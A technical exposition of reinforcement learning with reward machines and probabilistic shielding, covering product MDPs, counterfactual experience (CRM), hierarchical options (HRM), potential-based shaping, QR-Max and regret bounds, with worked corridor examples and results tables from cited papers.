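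Goodall and Belardinelli guarantee a limit on total risk by setting a small risk allowance for each step. Their method trains one policy for the task and a backup policy that minimises the probability of breaking the rule. At each step, the task policy proposes an action. The agent takes it if the risk of that action, followed by the backup policy, is within the step's allowance. Otherwise, it takes the backup policy's action. If the backup policy is safe enough at the start and the allowances add up to at most ε, the total probability of a violation is at most ε.

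For example, splitting a total limit of 0.05 equally over 100 steps allows a risk of 0.0005 per step. Goodall and Belardinelli note that an equal split is usually too cautious. In their experiments, they instead subtract each step's immediate risk from the remaining allowance, so a safe step leaves more for later.

### What each method has to know

A penalty requires no knowledge of how the environment behaves, but a shield requires predicting what an action might lead to. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a strict guarantee if the designer knows the parts of the dynamics that affect safety. The method in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) requires knowing only which transitions are possible. It estimates their probabilities while the agent learns and updates the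 shield as the estimates improve.

When risk estimates are uncertain, the designer has to choose between a robust shield and an optimistic one. Suppose an action's estimated risk is between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield assumes the worst case and blocks the action, while an optimistic one allows it. The robust shield is safer, but it may prevent the agent from collecting data that would show the action is acceptable. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also learns the probabilities from samples, and guarantees safety with high confidence under the worst case consistent with those samples.

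Goodall and Belardinelli compare three versions of their method. The exact version is given all the transition probabilities, the model-based version estimates them, and the model-free version estimates the risk of each action directly. The table gives their results for a small version of Pac-Man in which the agent was allowed to break the safety rule in at most 1% of episodes. The figures are averages over the last 100 training episodes of ten runs.

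| Method | Knows the transition probabilities | Episodes with a violation | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning without a penalty | no | 60.4% | 0.989 |
| Q-learning with a penalty | no | 11.7% | 0.925 |
| Constrained policy optimisation, a constrained-MDP method | no | 2.7% | 0.485 |
| Model-free version | no | 10.6% | 0.912 |
| Model-based version | no, estimates them | 1.6% | 0.063 |
| Exact version | yes | 0.3% | 0.995 |

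Only the exact version met the limit, and it also had the highest return. The model-based version came close to meeting the limit but hardly ever completed the task, and the model-free version was barely safer than using a penalty.

This was one of the harder environments. Both versions without prior knowledge had average safety below the target in four of nine environments, though some of the gaps were within the margin of error. Q-learning with a penalty fell short in five. Goodall and Belardinelli are generous when they write that both versions matched the required safety in almost all cases, with deviations mainly in larger environments.

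For the model-based version's guarantee to hold, the agent must try each action in each environment state a number of times that grows with (H/ε′)²|S|, where H is how many steps ahead the method looks, ε′ is the permitted error and |S| is the number of environment states. For 25 cells, ten steps and an error of 0.01, this expression is already 25 million. The model-free version's guarantee applies only in the limit of unlimited training. All of these methods assume that the labelling function detects every contact with lava.

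Goodall and Belardinelli also built a version for image inputs, which uses a neural network to simulate 512 continuations of each proposed action. In Seaquest, with the rule about returning divers within 30 steps, its violation rate was 86% lower than that of the same type of agent without any constraint, and its average score was higher, at 2,700 versus 2,440. A constrained-MDP method that adjusts its penalty during training reduced violations by 90% but scored only 580.

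These agents had no formal guarantee because each step had an allowance of 0.01 and an episode could last 27,000 steps, so the allowances could add up to far more than 1. The shield also reduced return more in a simulated driving task with obstacles, where it lowered the violation rate by 89% but average return fell from 20.6 to 7.9.

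## Combining the environment and the machine into one decision process

A reward machine determines the reward for every walk, but the agent still needs a policy for choosing actions. In the corridor, the environment state is the agent's cell, which alone is too little information for choosing actions in the ordered-key task.

### Policies that look only at the cell

A policy that picks one fixed move in each cell makes the same move every time the agent returns to cell 3, so the agent never reaches key B if that move is left, or key A if it is right. Five cells with two moves each give 32 such policies, and all of them earn 0 under both the lenient and the strict machine.

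An agent that moves at random can succeed, but slowly. Suppose it tosses a fair coin to choose its direction in cells 2, 3 and 4 and always walks away from the end walls. Under the lenient machine, it takes an average of 12 moves to reach key A, another 16 to reach key B and another 9 to reach the door, for a total of 37, compared with nine for the quickest walk. With γ = 0.9, its expected return is about 0.069, compared with 0.430 for the quickest walk. Tuning the three probabilities raises the agent's return only to about 0.073. Under the strict machine, half of the fair-coin agent's episodes fail because it reaches key B first, and its expected return drops to about 0.053.

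*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) gives an even smaller example of how much return an agent can lose when it can't tell states apart. The environment has two states that look the same to the agent. In each state, one action moves the agent to the other state and gives a reward of R, while the other action leaves it where it is and gives a reward of −R. The two actions swap roles between the states. The table gives the returns for R = 1 and γ = 0.9.

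| Policy | Return |
|---|---|
| The same action at every step | at best −8 |
| A fair coin at every step | 0 |
| The two actions in turn | at worst 8 |
| The right action for the current state | 10 |

The gaps grow in proportion to R, so there is no limit to what the agent can lose by confusing two states.

It is less clear how often random policies beat deterministic ones. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024) gives an example with three states in which the agent observes nothing and does best by choosing one of its two actions with a probability of about 0.39. But *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) cites experiments that cast doubt on whether random policies have a general advantage, and its own method searches only for deterministic policies. In the corridor, randomness clearly helps, because every deterministic policy on cells earns exactly 0.

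Learning does not solve this problem. Singh and colleagues prove that if an agent explores with a fixed random policy, Q-learning on its observations still converges under standard conditions. But each estimate is an average over situations the agent cannot tell apart, weighted by how often the agent visits them while exploring. If the agent then always takes the move with the highest estimate, it makes the same move every time it is in a given cell, so it earns 0 in the corridor.

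The agent needs only a little memory in the corridor. If it remembers its previous cell, it can start by going left, keep walking in the same direction and turn around at each end wall, which completes the task in nine moves. It can also complete the task in nine moves by following a fixed list (two left, four right, three left) without looking at the cell. Both methods depend on this layout and on moves that never go wrong. After a single slip, the list no longer matches the agent's position, and the agent that remembers its previous cell may turn back before reaching key B. The machine state is a more reliable memory because it is enough for any layout and any transition probabilities.

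### The product MDP

The product MDP, also called the cross-product MDP, is a decision process whose states are pairs ⟨s, u⟩ of an environment state and a machine state. Its actions and discount factor are those of the environment. Toro Icarte and colleagues define the rest as follows, here for a simple reward machine. Let σ = L(s, a, s′) be the set of events that are true on a step. While u is a live state, the transition probabilities are

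p′(⟨s′, u′⟩ | ⟨s, u⟩, a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, σ), and 0 otherwise,

and the reward is

r′(⟨s, u⟩, a, ⟨s′, u′⟩) = δᵣ(u, σ).

If u is a terminal state, the machine stays there and every reward is 0.

For example, if the agent is in cell 4 with key A, its product state is ⟨4, u₁⟩. Moving right takes it to cell 5, where event B is true, so the machine moves to u₂. The product therefore gives ⟨5, u₂⟩ a probability of 1 and ⟨5, u₁⟩ a probability of 0. All randomness comes from the environment, because the machine's current state and the environment step determine its next state.

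A program that runs the product does five things at each step:

1. The agent chooses an action a, based on s and u.
2. The environment moves to s′, and the agent observes it.
3. The labelling function determines the true events, σ = L(s, a, s′).
4. The machine pays the reward δᵣ(u, σ).
5. The machine moves to δᵤ(u, σ), and the next step begins.

The fourth and fifth operations both use the old machine state u. If a program moves the machine first and then looks up the reward with the new state, the agent in the corridor never earns any reward, because its last step takes the machine to success and the reward from a terminal state is 0.

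*Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* uses labels that depend only on the current state and the action, so the reward in its product depends only on the current pair and the action. This would work in the corridor, where the cell and the move determine the next cell. On a slippery floor, the label would be the same whether or not the agent reached the door.

### Why the two descriptions are equivalent

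The history s₀, a₀, s₁, …, sₜ determines the machine states u₁, …, uₜ, because the machine starts in u₀ and each later state follows from the previous one and the agent's latest step. Each history in the environment therefore matches exactly one possible history in the product, the one that pairs each environment state with the correct machine state.

Now take any policy π on pairs. An agent can follow it in the original environment by working out the current machine state from the history. If the starting state s₀ has probability μ(s₀), the probability of the history is

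μ(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀, u₀) p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁, u₁) p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

Each history has the same probability in the product, because the factors for the agent's choices are identical and p′ equals p whenever the machine state is the correct one. Histories with a wrong machine state have probability 0. Each step gives the reward δᵣ(u, σ) in both descriptions, so each history also has the same return. The policy therefore has the same expected return in both.

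The same matching works for policies that use the whole history, so the best expected return is the same in both descriptions. The product is a finite MDP with a Markov reward, and with γ below 1 every such MDP has an optimal policy that picks one fixed action in each state. Each state of the product is a pair of a cell and a machine state, so some policy that depends only on the current pair is optimal even among policies that use the whole history.

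Thiébaux and colleagues prove a more general version for any enlarged state that meets two conditions, both of which the product meets. First, for each possible step in the environment, every enlarged copy of the state where the step starts must have exactly one matching successor, with the same probability. Second, the enlarged state must give the same reward as the history it represents.

Their two-state example, in which the agent earns a reward only the first time p becomes true, illustrates the equivalence when outcomes are random. While p is false, action a makes it true with probability 0.1 and action b with probability 0.5. If the agent always chooses b, the history in which p becomes true on the second step has probability 0.25, whether or not the description includes the machine state. If the reward is 1 and γ = 0.9, choosing b until p becomes true has an expected return of 0.909,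 compared with 0.526 for a. A reward machine with the states "not yet" and "done" gives this task three reachable pairs. Thiébaux and colleagues' version needs four states because it attaches rewards to states instead of steps.

A designer can also put several machines into the product. In *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)*, Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2017) build one automaton for each rewarded formula, add all the automaton states to the environment state and give the agent the sum of the rewards. Adding a reward then only requires adding an automaton. They also prove that if each automaton is as small as possible, the product is too. The theorem does not account for which sequences the environment can produce. Suppose the agent in the corridor also received a bonus for its first visit to cell 4. A second automaton with two states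 would record the visit, which makes 3 × 2 = 6 live combinations. But the agent cannot reach key B without passing through cell 4, so the combination of u₂ and "cell 4 not yet visited" never occurs.

The first step of the proof fails for probabilistic reward machines, whose next state is random. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines*, Lin and Zhang (2025) give the example of a warehouse robot that has to fetch and deliver an item. There is a 20% chance that the item is not ready when the robot arrives, and a 10% chance that the delivery location is occupied. The product is still an MDP, with p(s′ | s, a) multiplied by the probability of the machine's move, but the agent has to observe the machine state because it can no longer work it out from its route alone.

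### The best moves in the corridor

The value of a pair, V(s, u), is the highest expected return the agent can achieve from there. It satisfies the Bellman equation

V(s, u) = maxₐ Σ p(s′ | s, a) [δᵣ(u, σ) + γV(s′, u′)],

where the sum is over the possible next states s′, u′ is the machine state after the step, and V is 0 once the task is over.

In the lenient corridor task, every move has only one outcome, so we can compute the values by working backwards from the door. In cell 3 with both keys, going left earns 1 immediately, so V(3, u₂) = 1. Cell 4 is one move further, so V(4, u₂) = 0.9, and V(5, u₂) = 0.81. An agent in cell 4 that has only key A moves right onto key B, which changes the machine state to u₂, so V(4, u₁) = 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. The table shows the values calculated this way back to the start. A dash marks a pair that the agent can never reach.

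| Machine state | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀, no progress | – | 0.478 | 0.430 | 0.387 | 0.349 | left |
| u₁, key A | 0.531 | 0.590 | 0.656 | 0.729 | – | right |
| u₂, key A and then key B | – | – | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.810 | left |

Cell 3 has three different values and two different best moves. The next table gives the return for each first move from cell 3 if the agent acts optimally afterwards.

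| Machine state in cell 3 | Go left | Go right |
|---|---|---|
| u₀ | 0.430 | 0.349 |
| u₁ | 0.531 | 0.656 |
| u₂ | 1.000 | 0.810 |

Each wrong move adds two moves to the agent's path, one to leave and one to come back, so the lower number in each row is 0.81 times the higher one. A policy that cannot distinguish the rows must go left with the same probability in all three.

In the corridor, the machine state alone would be enough to choose a move, since the best direction is the same in every cell of a row. This is peculiar to a one-dimensional world. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* describes a grid in which an agent takes a basket of laundry to a washing machine and needs an access card from another location. It can fetch the card or the basket first, and both orders are equally good. The machine state records what the agent is carrying, but the direction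 it should walk also depends on its location.

### Which pairs the agent can reach

The corridor has five cells and the machine has three live states, which makes 15 live pairs. A program can find the reachable ones by starting from ⟨3, u₀⟩, adding every pair that one move can lead to, and repeating this until nothing new appears. For the lenient machine, it finds 11:

- With u₀, the agent can be in cells 2, 3, 4 and 5. It cannot be in cell 1, because entering that cell collects key A and moves the machine to u₁.
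- With u₁, it can be in cells 1, 2, 3 and 4. Entering cell 5 collects key B.
- With u₂, it can be in cells 3, 4 and 5. Entering cell 2 ends the episode, so the agent never gets back to cell 1 either.

The strict machine has ten reachable live pairs, because an agent that enters cell 5 in state u₀ fails at once. If the episode continued after a failure, the failure state would add one pair for each of the five cells.

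Four unreachable pairs are harmless in a table of this size, but unreachable pairs matter more in large products. Thiébaux and colleagues designed their reward language and its translation into an MDP for planning methods that create states only when a search from the start reaches them. Shehab and colleagues define the policy only on accessible pairs, so it need not specify an action for situations that cannot arise.

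### Why the size of the product overstates the difficulty

With |S| environment states, |U| live machine states and |A| actions, the product has |S||U||A| combinations of pair and action, which is 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 in the corridor. A program that treats each pair as an unrelated state has to learn the outcomes of all 30 separately. But a step left from cell 4 leads to cell 3 whatever keys the agent holds, so there are only 5 × 2 = 10 environment outcomes to learn. The machine's moves are deterministic and follow from a table that the designer wrote.

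The difference in size between the product and the environment grows with the number of machine states. On a grid of 108 cells with four moves, the environment has 432 combinations of cell and move. A task with ten keys in any order has 1,024 live machine states, so the product has 442,368 combinations of cell, machine state and move.

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi, 2025) uses this observation to build an algorithm called QR-Max. It is based on R-Max, which assumes that any action the agent has not tried often enough leads to the highest possible return. This assumption makes the agent explore until it has a reliable model. QR-Max keeps separate counts for the environment and the machine, so the agent can use what it learns about a cell in one machine state in all the others.

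QR-Max does not need the machine's transition table, as long as the agent can see which state the machine is in after each step. Because the machine is deterministic, one observation of each combination of machine state and new cell is enough. Trapasso and colleagues required 39 observations of each environment state and action in their experiments. On a slippery version of the corridor, QR-Max would then need 10 × 39 + 15 = 405 observations, compared with 30 × 39 = 1,170 for R-Max on pairs.

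They tested the method on grids with random outcomes and stopped training when the agent's returns were statistically indistinguishable from those of an optimal policy. The table gives the average number of steps over ten runs.

| Task | R-Max on pairs | QR-Max | QR-Max with the machine given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 by 10 grid: letter, then coffee, then office | 49,759 | 14,483 | 4,150 |
| 12 by 9 office grid with penalties for touching ornaments | 272,080 | 24,222 | 3,125 |
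| 15 by 15 maze with a good and a poor coffee machine | 82,000 | 20,150 | 5,630 |

The first task has three stages, and QR-Max needed a bit less than a third of the steps R-Max did, roughly the saving expected from sharing one model across three stages. Trapasso and colleagues describe their approach as one to two orders of magnitude more efficient than R-Max, but in these results that is true only of the version given the machine, which needed 12 to 87 times fewer steps. Plain QR-Max needed 3 to 11 times fewer. In theory too, the extra machine states need not make learning much slower, because the leading term in Lin and Zhang's bound on the reward lost during learning does not depend on the number of machine states.

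A larger product still requires more computation. The agent needs an action for every pair it may reach, and QR-Max stores a value for each action in each pair, updating these values repeatedly as its model improves. With ten keys, an agent with a perfect map of the grid would need less exploration but would still have to plan over about 110,000 pairs.

### What the equivalence assumes

The proof relies on correct labels. If a faulty detector misses key A, the machine stays in u₀ while the agent walks on with the key, and an agent following the table above then goes back to the left. A detector that always makes the same mistake on the same step still produces a valid MDP, but not for the task the designer intended.

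The agent must also know the machine state. It can track the state itself if it has the machine and the labelling function, or the program that runs the machine can report the state after each step. If neither is possible, Trapasso and colleagues treat the problem as partially observable and leave it outside the scope of their method.

Finally, the environment's dynamics must be Markov in the environment state. Suppose the door in the corridor jammed after the agent passed through it twice. The success of a step left from cell 3 would then depend on how often the agent had used the door, which neither the cell nor the machine state records. The designer would have to add that count to the environment state. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* states that adding a perfect machine state to the agent's observation makes the process Markov,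 but this is true only if the observation includes everything else that affects what happens next.

Sometimes the machine state records the missing information. If a robot slips more often while it carries coffee, the office machine's states u₀ and u₁ separate the two cases, so the pairs still form an MDP. But the transition probabilities then depend on the machine state, and an agent that shares its experience between u₀ and u₁ would learn the wrong ones. Either the agent has to learn about each pair separately, or the designer has to add "carrying coffee" to the environment state.

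## Learning a policy in the combined process

The corridor's values in the previous section came from a calculation that used the complete map. A learning agent has no map, so it has to estimate the values from its own steps. With Q-learning on pairs, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, u, a) of the return from taking action a in the pair ⟨s, u⟩ and acting optimally afterwards. After each step, it moves that estimate part of the way towards a target:

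Q(s, u, a) ← Q(s, u, a) + α [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, u′, a′) − Q(s, u, a)].

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, determines how far the estimate moves. If the step ends the task, the target is just r. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it picks one at random, so that it keeps trying alternatives.

This is slow when rewards are rare. If all estimates in the corridor start at 0, none changes before the first success, which takes a coin-tossing agent 37 moves on average under the lenient machine. With plain Q-learning, that success changes only the estimate for going left from cell 3 with both keys. If the agent then repeats the nine-move walk, each further success makes the estimate for one earlier move positive, so the estimate for the first move stays at 0 until the ninth success.

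### Counterfactual experience

The agent can learn more from each step if it has the machine's transition table. After moving from s to s′, it knows which events σ occurred and can look up what the machine would have done in any other machine state. Toro Icarte and colleagues use this in a method called counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM). After every real step, the agent applies the update rule once for each live machine state ū, with the reward δᵣ(ū, σ) and the next machine state δᵤ(ū, σ).

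Suppose the agent starts in cell 3 without keys and moves left onto the door. With α = 0.5, CRM makes three updates.

| Machine state in the copy | Next machine state | Reward | New estimate for "left from cell 3" |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀, no progress (the real one) | u₀ | 0 | 0 |
| u₁, key A | u₁ | 0 | 0 |
| u₂, key A and then key B | success | 1 | 0.5 |

The real step gives no reward, but its copy for u₂ gives a reward of 1, so the agent learns about the last move of the task on its first move.

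If the agent keeps repeating the nine-move walk, CRM only reduces the number of walks needed for a positive estimate of the first move from nine to seven. More importantly, CRM lets the agent learn without succeeding. Suppose the agent always walks through cells 4, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 2 and 3, and the program then restarts it without treating the cut-off as the end of the task. The agent never earns a reward, so it learns nothing with plain Q-learning on pairs. But those eight moves include every move that the best walk needs, and with CRM the agent learns the correct value of each one in every machine state.

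CRM keeps the convergence guarantee of tabular Q-learning. The standard proof requires enough exploration, a learning rate that shrinks suitably, and experiences that occur with the right probability. A copy for ū meets the last condition because the probability of reaching s′ is p(s′ | s, a) in every machine state. The agent may have chosen the action for a different stage of the task, but Q-learning is off-policy, so it can learn the best policy from steps that any other policy produced.

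The guarantee does not cover the robot that slips more often while carrying coffee, and more training would not correct its estimates.

The 2018 version of the method, Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), stores a separate set of estimates for each machine state and updates all of them after every step. Toro Icarte and colleagues proved that QRM converges by showing that each update is an ordinary Q-learning update on the product MDP. When the estimates are stored in a table, QRM and CRM make identical updates.

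The two methods differ when neural networks estimate the values. QRM trains one network per machine state, while CRM trains a single network that takes the machine state as an extra input. In the water world, Toro Icarte and colleagues found that the methods performed about equally well, but CRM needed a much larger network. Its three layers of 1,024 units have about 2.1 million connections between them, compared with about 20,000 in each of QRM's networks, which have six layers of 64 units. CRM is much easier to program, because it only adds entries to the replay buffer, the store of past steps that the network learns from.

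CRM resembles hindsight experience replay, which relabels a step as if the agent had been pursuing a different goal. Hindsight experience replay can generalise to goals the agent has never pursued, but CRM cannot generalise to new reward machines. However, a reward machine can represent tasks that a single goal state cannot, such as reaching one ball without touching the others.

Later work applies the same method to other kinds of memory. *About Time* (2025) adds clocks to reward machines, so that a task can include time limits, and replays each step with different clock readings. This gave significantly higher returns and shorter episodes in taxi and frozen-lake tasks. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) replays steps for every state of an automaton built automatically from a temporal logic formula.

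### Learning one subtask at a time

Hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM) splits the task into options. An option is a policy for one subtask, with rules for when it can start and end. HRM has one option for each pair of machine states that a transition connects. The option from u to v can start whenever the machine is in u, and it ends when the machine leaves u. Its policy needs only the environment state as input, since the machine state stays the same while the option runs.

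An option's policy learns from the task's ordinary reward plus a bonus if the machine moves to v, and a penalty if it moves to some other state. All options learn from every step, as in CRM. A high-level policy uses the current pair to choose the next option, and learns from the reward that accumulates until the option ends.

In the office task with coffee and mail, for instance, the high-level policy can choose between fetching the coffee and fetching the mail, depending on which is closer. The machine has nine transitions between pairs of states, four of which are loops from a state to itself. In their experiments, Toro Icarte and colleagues left out the loops and the options that lead to failure, because no good policy in those tasks would choose them.

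HRM can learn a worse route because each option ends its subtask as quickly as possible, regardless of what comes next. Suppose one coffee machine is 3 steps from the agent and 10 from the office, while another is 5 steps from the agent and 4 from the office. With γ = 0.9 and a bonus of 1, the coffee option values the near machine at γ² = 0.81 and the far one at γ⁴ = 0.66, so it goes to the near one. The whole delivery then takes 13 steps instead of 9, and its return is 0.28 instead of 0.43.

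The high-level policy cannot correct this, because it has only one option for fetching coffee. A designer could give the two coffee machines separate events and separate states in the reward machine. The reward machine would then be larger than necessary, since the same steps earn reward after either coffee machine, but the high-level policy would have an option for each and could learn to choose the far one.

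### Reward shaping from the machine

To reward progress during the task, potential-based shaping assigns a number Φ, the potential, to every state and replaces each reward r with

r + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state).

Toro Icarte and colleagues calculate the potentials from the machine alone. They assume the agent can make any set of events happen at will, find the best return from each machine state under that assumption, and use its negative as the potential. In the office task with γ = 0.9, an agent carrying coffee could earn 1 immediately, so the potential of u₁ is −1. An agent without coffee could earn 1 one step later, so the potential of u₀ is −0.9. Terminal states have a potential of 0.

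| Transition | Original reward | Extra reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ to u₀, still without coffee | 0 | 0.9 × (−0.9) + 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.09 |
| u₀ to u₁, fetches coffee | 0 | 0.9 × (−1) + 0.9 = 0 | 0 |
| u₀ to failure, breaks a decoration | 0 | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 | 0.9 |
| u₁ to u₁, still carrying coffee | 0 | 0.9 × (−1) + 1 = 0.1 | 0.1 |
| u₁ to failure, breaks a decoration | 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 |
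| u₁ to success, delivers coffee | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 2 |

The optimal policy is unchanged even though breaking a decoration now earns 0.9 or 1, because the extra rewards add the same amount to the return on every walk. Each potential after the starting one appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the discounting makes the two cancel. Only the starting potential remains, so the extra return is always 0.9.

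| What the agent does | Original return | Extra return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a decoration on the first step | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Walks around without coffee forever | 0 | 0.09 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Fetches coffee on step 3 and delivers it on step 9 | 0.43 | 0.9 | 1.33 |

The optimal policy could change if a designer gave failure a different potential from success to keep the agent from benefiting by breaking a decoration. The extra return would then depend on how the episode ended.

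A time limit can also prevent the cancellation. If a program stops episodes after 100 steps and treats the cut-off as an ordinary end, the last potential never cancels. With γ = 0.9 the effect is negligible, but with γ = 0.99 an agent that wanders without coffee until the cut-off has a return of only 0.63, compared with 0.99 for breaking a decoration. To avoid this, the program has to add the estimated value of the next state at the cut-off, as if the episode continued.

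When the agent stores its estimates in a table, shaping has the same effect as changing the starting estimates. If Q′ is the shaped agent's estimate, then Q′ + Φ follows exactly the same updates as ordinary Q-learning. Toro Icarte and colleagues started every estimate at 2 in their grid experiments to encourage exploration. Their shaped agent in the office task therefore behaved like an unshaped one with starting estimates of 1.1 in u₀ and 1.0 in u₁. No true value exceeds 1, so these estimates still encourage exploration but take less experience to correct than a starting estimate of 2.

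This equivalence does not hold for neural networks, whose estimates usually start near 0. Breaking a decoration at first looks ten times as good as an ordinary step to an agent that uses such a network.

### The original comparison

Toro Icarte and colleagues compared these methods in four environments. They measured average reward per step because discounted returns exaggerate small differences. If the best policy takes 100 steps and another takes 104, the second earns 96% as much reward per step, but its discounted return with γ = 0.9 is 66% of the best.

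In each of 60 trials in the office grid, the agent switched between four tasks: delivering coffee, delivering mail, delivering both, and patrolling four locations. Agents with CRM quickly learned to do all four optimally, well ahead of plain Q-learning on pairs. HRM agents improved fastest at first but settled on worse policies. When agents learned only to deliver both coffee and mail, CRM's lead over plain Q-learning was smaller, because each step was shared among fewer machine states.

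The pattern was the same on ten random maps of the Minecraft grid, but the gap was wider because rewards there are harder to find. Shaping helped plain Q-learning and CRM in both grids but made HRM worse. Toro Icarte and colleagues were not certain why shaping hurt HRM.

In the water world, neural networks replaced the tables. CRM agents again ended with the best policies, whether they learned ten tasks together or only a strict sequence of three colours. Shaping lowered the performance of every method in the ten-task experiment.

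The last environment was HalfCheetah, a simulated robot that can apply any amount of force at each of its six joints. In the first task, it had to run back and forth between two points for 1,000 steps, earning a reward of 1,000 per lap minus a small penalty for effort. By the end of training, agents averaged about 9 laps with CRM and 6 with HRM. The CRM agents learned to slow down before each turning point, while the HRM agents arrived at full speed and overshot, because the option for reaching a point ends there. Without either method, the learning algorithm did no better than random behaviour, even after 30 million steps.

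Toro Icarte and colleagues designed a second HalfCheetah task to be hard for CRM. The robot had to run past four markers to a fifth, and earned a reward of 1,000 only when it reached the fifth. Copying steps for other machine states does little to make this reward easier to find, since the robot still has to reach the last marker before any copy can earn it. In the first task, a robot that runs to the wrong end still produces a useful copy. HRM agents received a bonus at every marker and learned to finish in under 90 steps. Some CRM agents finished in 120 steps, but their results were unreliable.

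CRM and HRM learn more from each step but usually need more computing time. At each step, CRM makes one update per machine state and HRM makes one per option. When an agent learns several tasks together, these updates cover the machines for all the tasks. The table gives average running times without shaping.

| Experiment | Learning on pairs | CRM | HRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, one task | 2.5 seconds | 11.9 seconds | 16.1 seconds |
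| Office, four tasks | 2.9 seconds | 32.1 seconds | 38.6 seconds |
| Minecraft, one task | 0.9 minutes | 6.3 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Minecraft, ten tasks | 1.3 minutes | 49.2 minutes | 62.4 minutes |
| Water world, one task | 3.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.8 hours |
| Water world, ten tasks | 3.1 hours | 23.4 hours | 37.1 hours |
| HalfCheetah, laps | 7.7 hours | 6.4 hours | 5.2 hours |
| HalfCheetah, five markers | 7.1 hours | 7.4 hours | 5.7 hours |

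The extra updates are independent, so a program can run them in parallel. On a physical robot, where each step takes time and causes wear, the extra computation is usually worth it.

### Guarantees on how fast an agent can learn

Regret is the reward an agent loses while learning, compared with an agent that follows the best policy from the start. It indicates how long learning takes, which a guarantee of convergence "in the limit" does not. In *Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret*, Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues (2023) gave the first regret bounds designed for reward machines. They assume that the agent knows the machine but not the environment, and they measure the average reward per step in a task that never ends.

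Their algorithm counts the outcomes of each action in each environment state, regardless of the machine state. It uses these counts to work out which transition probabilities are still plausible, then follows the policy that would earn the most reward under the most favourable of them. It plans again whenever the number of observations for some state and action has doubled.

The gain over a generic algorithm on the product has two sources. First, the agent learns the environment once instead of once per machine state. Second, the bounds use different diameters. A diameter is the expected number of steps on the fastest route between the two states that are hardest to travel between. A generic bound uses the diameter of the whole product, while Bourel and colleagues mostly use a restricted diameter, which covers only the machine states that can be entered in one step from the current pair.

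The full diameter can be much larger than the restricted diameters. In one example, the machine's states form a ring, and the agent needs about 1/δ steps to move to a neighbouring state. With 20 states and δ = 0.1, the full diameter is about 101 steps, while the restricted diameters are 10 and about 21.

For a machine with |U| states, the bound is lower than the generic one by a factor of between |U| and |U|² in runs of moderate length, and between √|U| and |U|^(3/2) in very long runs. For a patrol of four rooms, these ranges are 4 to 16 and 2 to 8. A run is very long when the logarithm of the number of steps exceeds the number of environment states. With only 25 cells, that already takes more than ten billion steps, so the first range usually applies. The bound also has a second term that still includes the full diameter, so the largest gains require an environment that is large compared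 with the machine.

In experiments with patrol tasks on a six-state chain and in grids of two and four rooms, Bourel and colleagues found much lower regret with their approach than with three generic algorithms. Their analysis requires that the agent can get from any pair of environment and machine states to any other. Patrol tasks meet this requirement, but the corridor task would have to restart after each success to meet it.

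Lin and Zhang study tasks that come in episodes of H steps. They show that the leading term of a generic algorithm's regret must grow with √|U|, where |U| is the number of machine states, whereas the leading term for their own algorithm does not depend on |U|. For the machine with ten keys in any order, which has 1,024 live states, the difference is a factor of 32. But this leading term dominates only after about H³|S|³|A|² steps, where |S| is the number of environment states and |A| the number of actions. With 25 cells, four moves and episodes of 20 steps, that is about two billion steps.

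The practical gains appeared much sooner. In tests, the advantage over Bourel and colleagues' algorithms was unclear on a chain of 5 states but grew on chains of 10 and 15.

The agent can also learn efficiently when the machine's transitions are random and unknown, provided it can observe the machine state. In *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret*, the regret bound grows with √(|U|²E + |S|²|A|), where E is the largest number of labels that matter in any machine state, while the generic bound grows with |U||S|√|A|. With 10 machine states, 3 relevant labels, 100 environment states and 4 actions, these come to about 201 and 2,000. Almost all of the 201 comes from the environment term, |S|²|A|, so learning the machine adds little to the bound.

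### Model-based learning against counterfactual experience

All of these guarantees rely on an explicit model of the environment, which CRM does not build. The QR-Max experiments show how much difference a model can make. Trapasso and colleagues also ran QRM, which is equivalent to CRM in the tabular case, on their three grids. The last column shows the version of QR-Max that receives the reward machine, so it has the same information about the task as QRM.

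| Task | Steps with QRM | Steps with QR-Max and the machine given |
|---|---|---|
| 10 by 10 grid: letter, coffee, office | 162,040 | 4,150 |
| 12 by 9 office grid with penalties | 225,140 | 3,125 |
| 15 by 15 maze with two coffee machines | 9,910,340 | 5,630 |

QRM needed 39 and 72 times as many steps as QR-Max on the first two tasks, and about 1,760 times as many on the third. In the maze, delivering coffee earns 1 if it comes from the nearer machine and 1,000 if it comes from the better one. The QRM agents kept returning to the nearer machine for millions of steps. QR-Max's optimism about untried actions leads its agents to explore, while QRM's counterfactual copies only reuse the steps its agents take.

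QR-Max stores its counts in tables, which limits it to finite environments. For continuous environments, Trapasso and colleagues use hashing to group similar states and treat each group as one state. On continuous versions of a frozen lake and the office, the resulting agent came close to the best policy in about 50 episodes, while a deep Q-network needed more than 500. The formal guarantee requires states in the same group to be close together, which the hashing makes likely but not certain.

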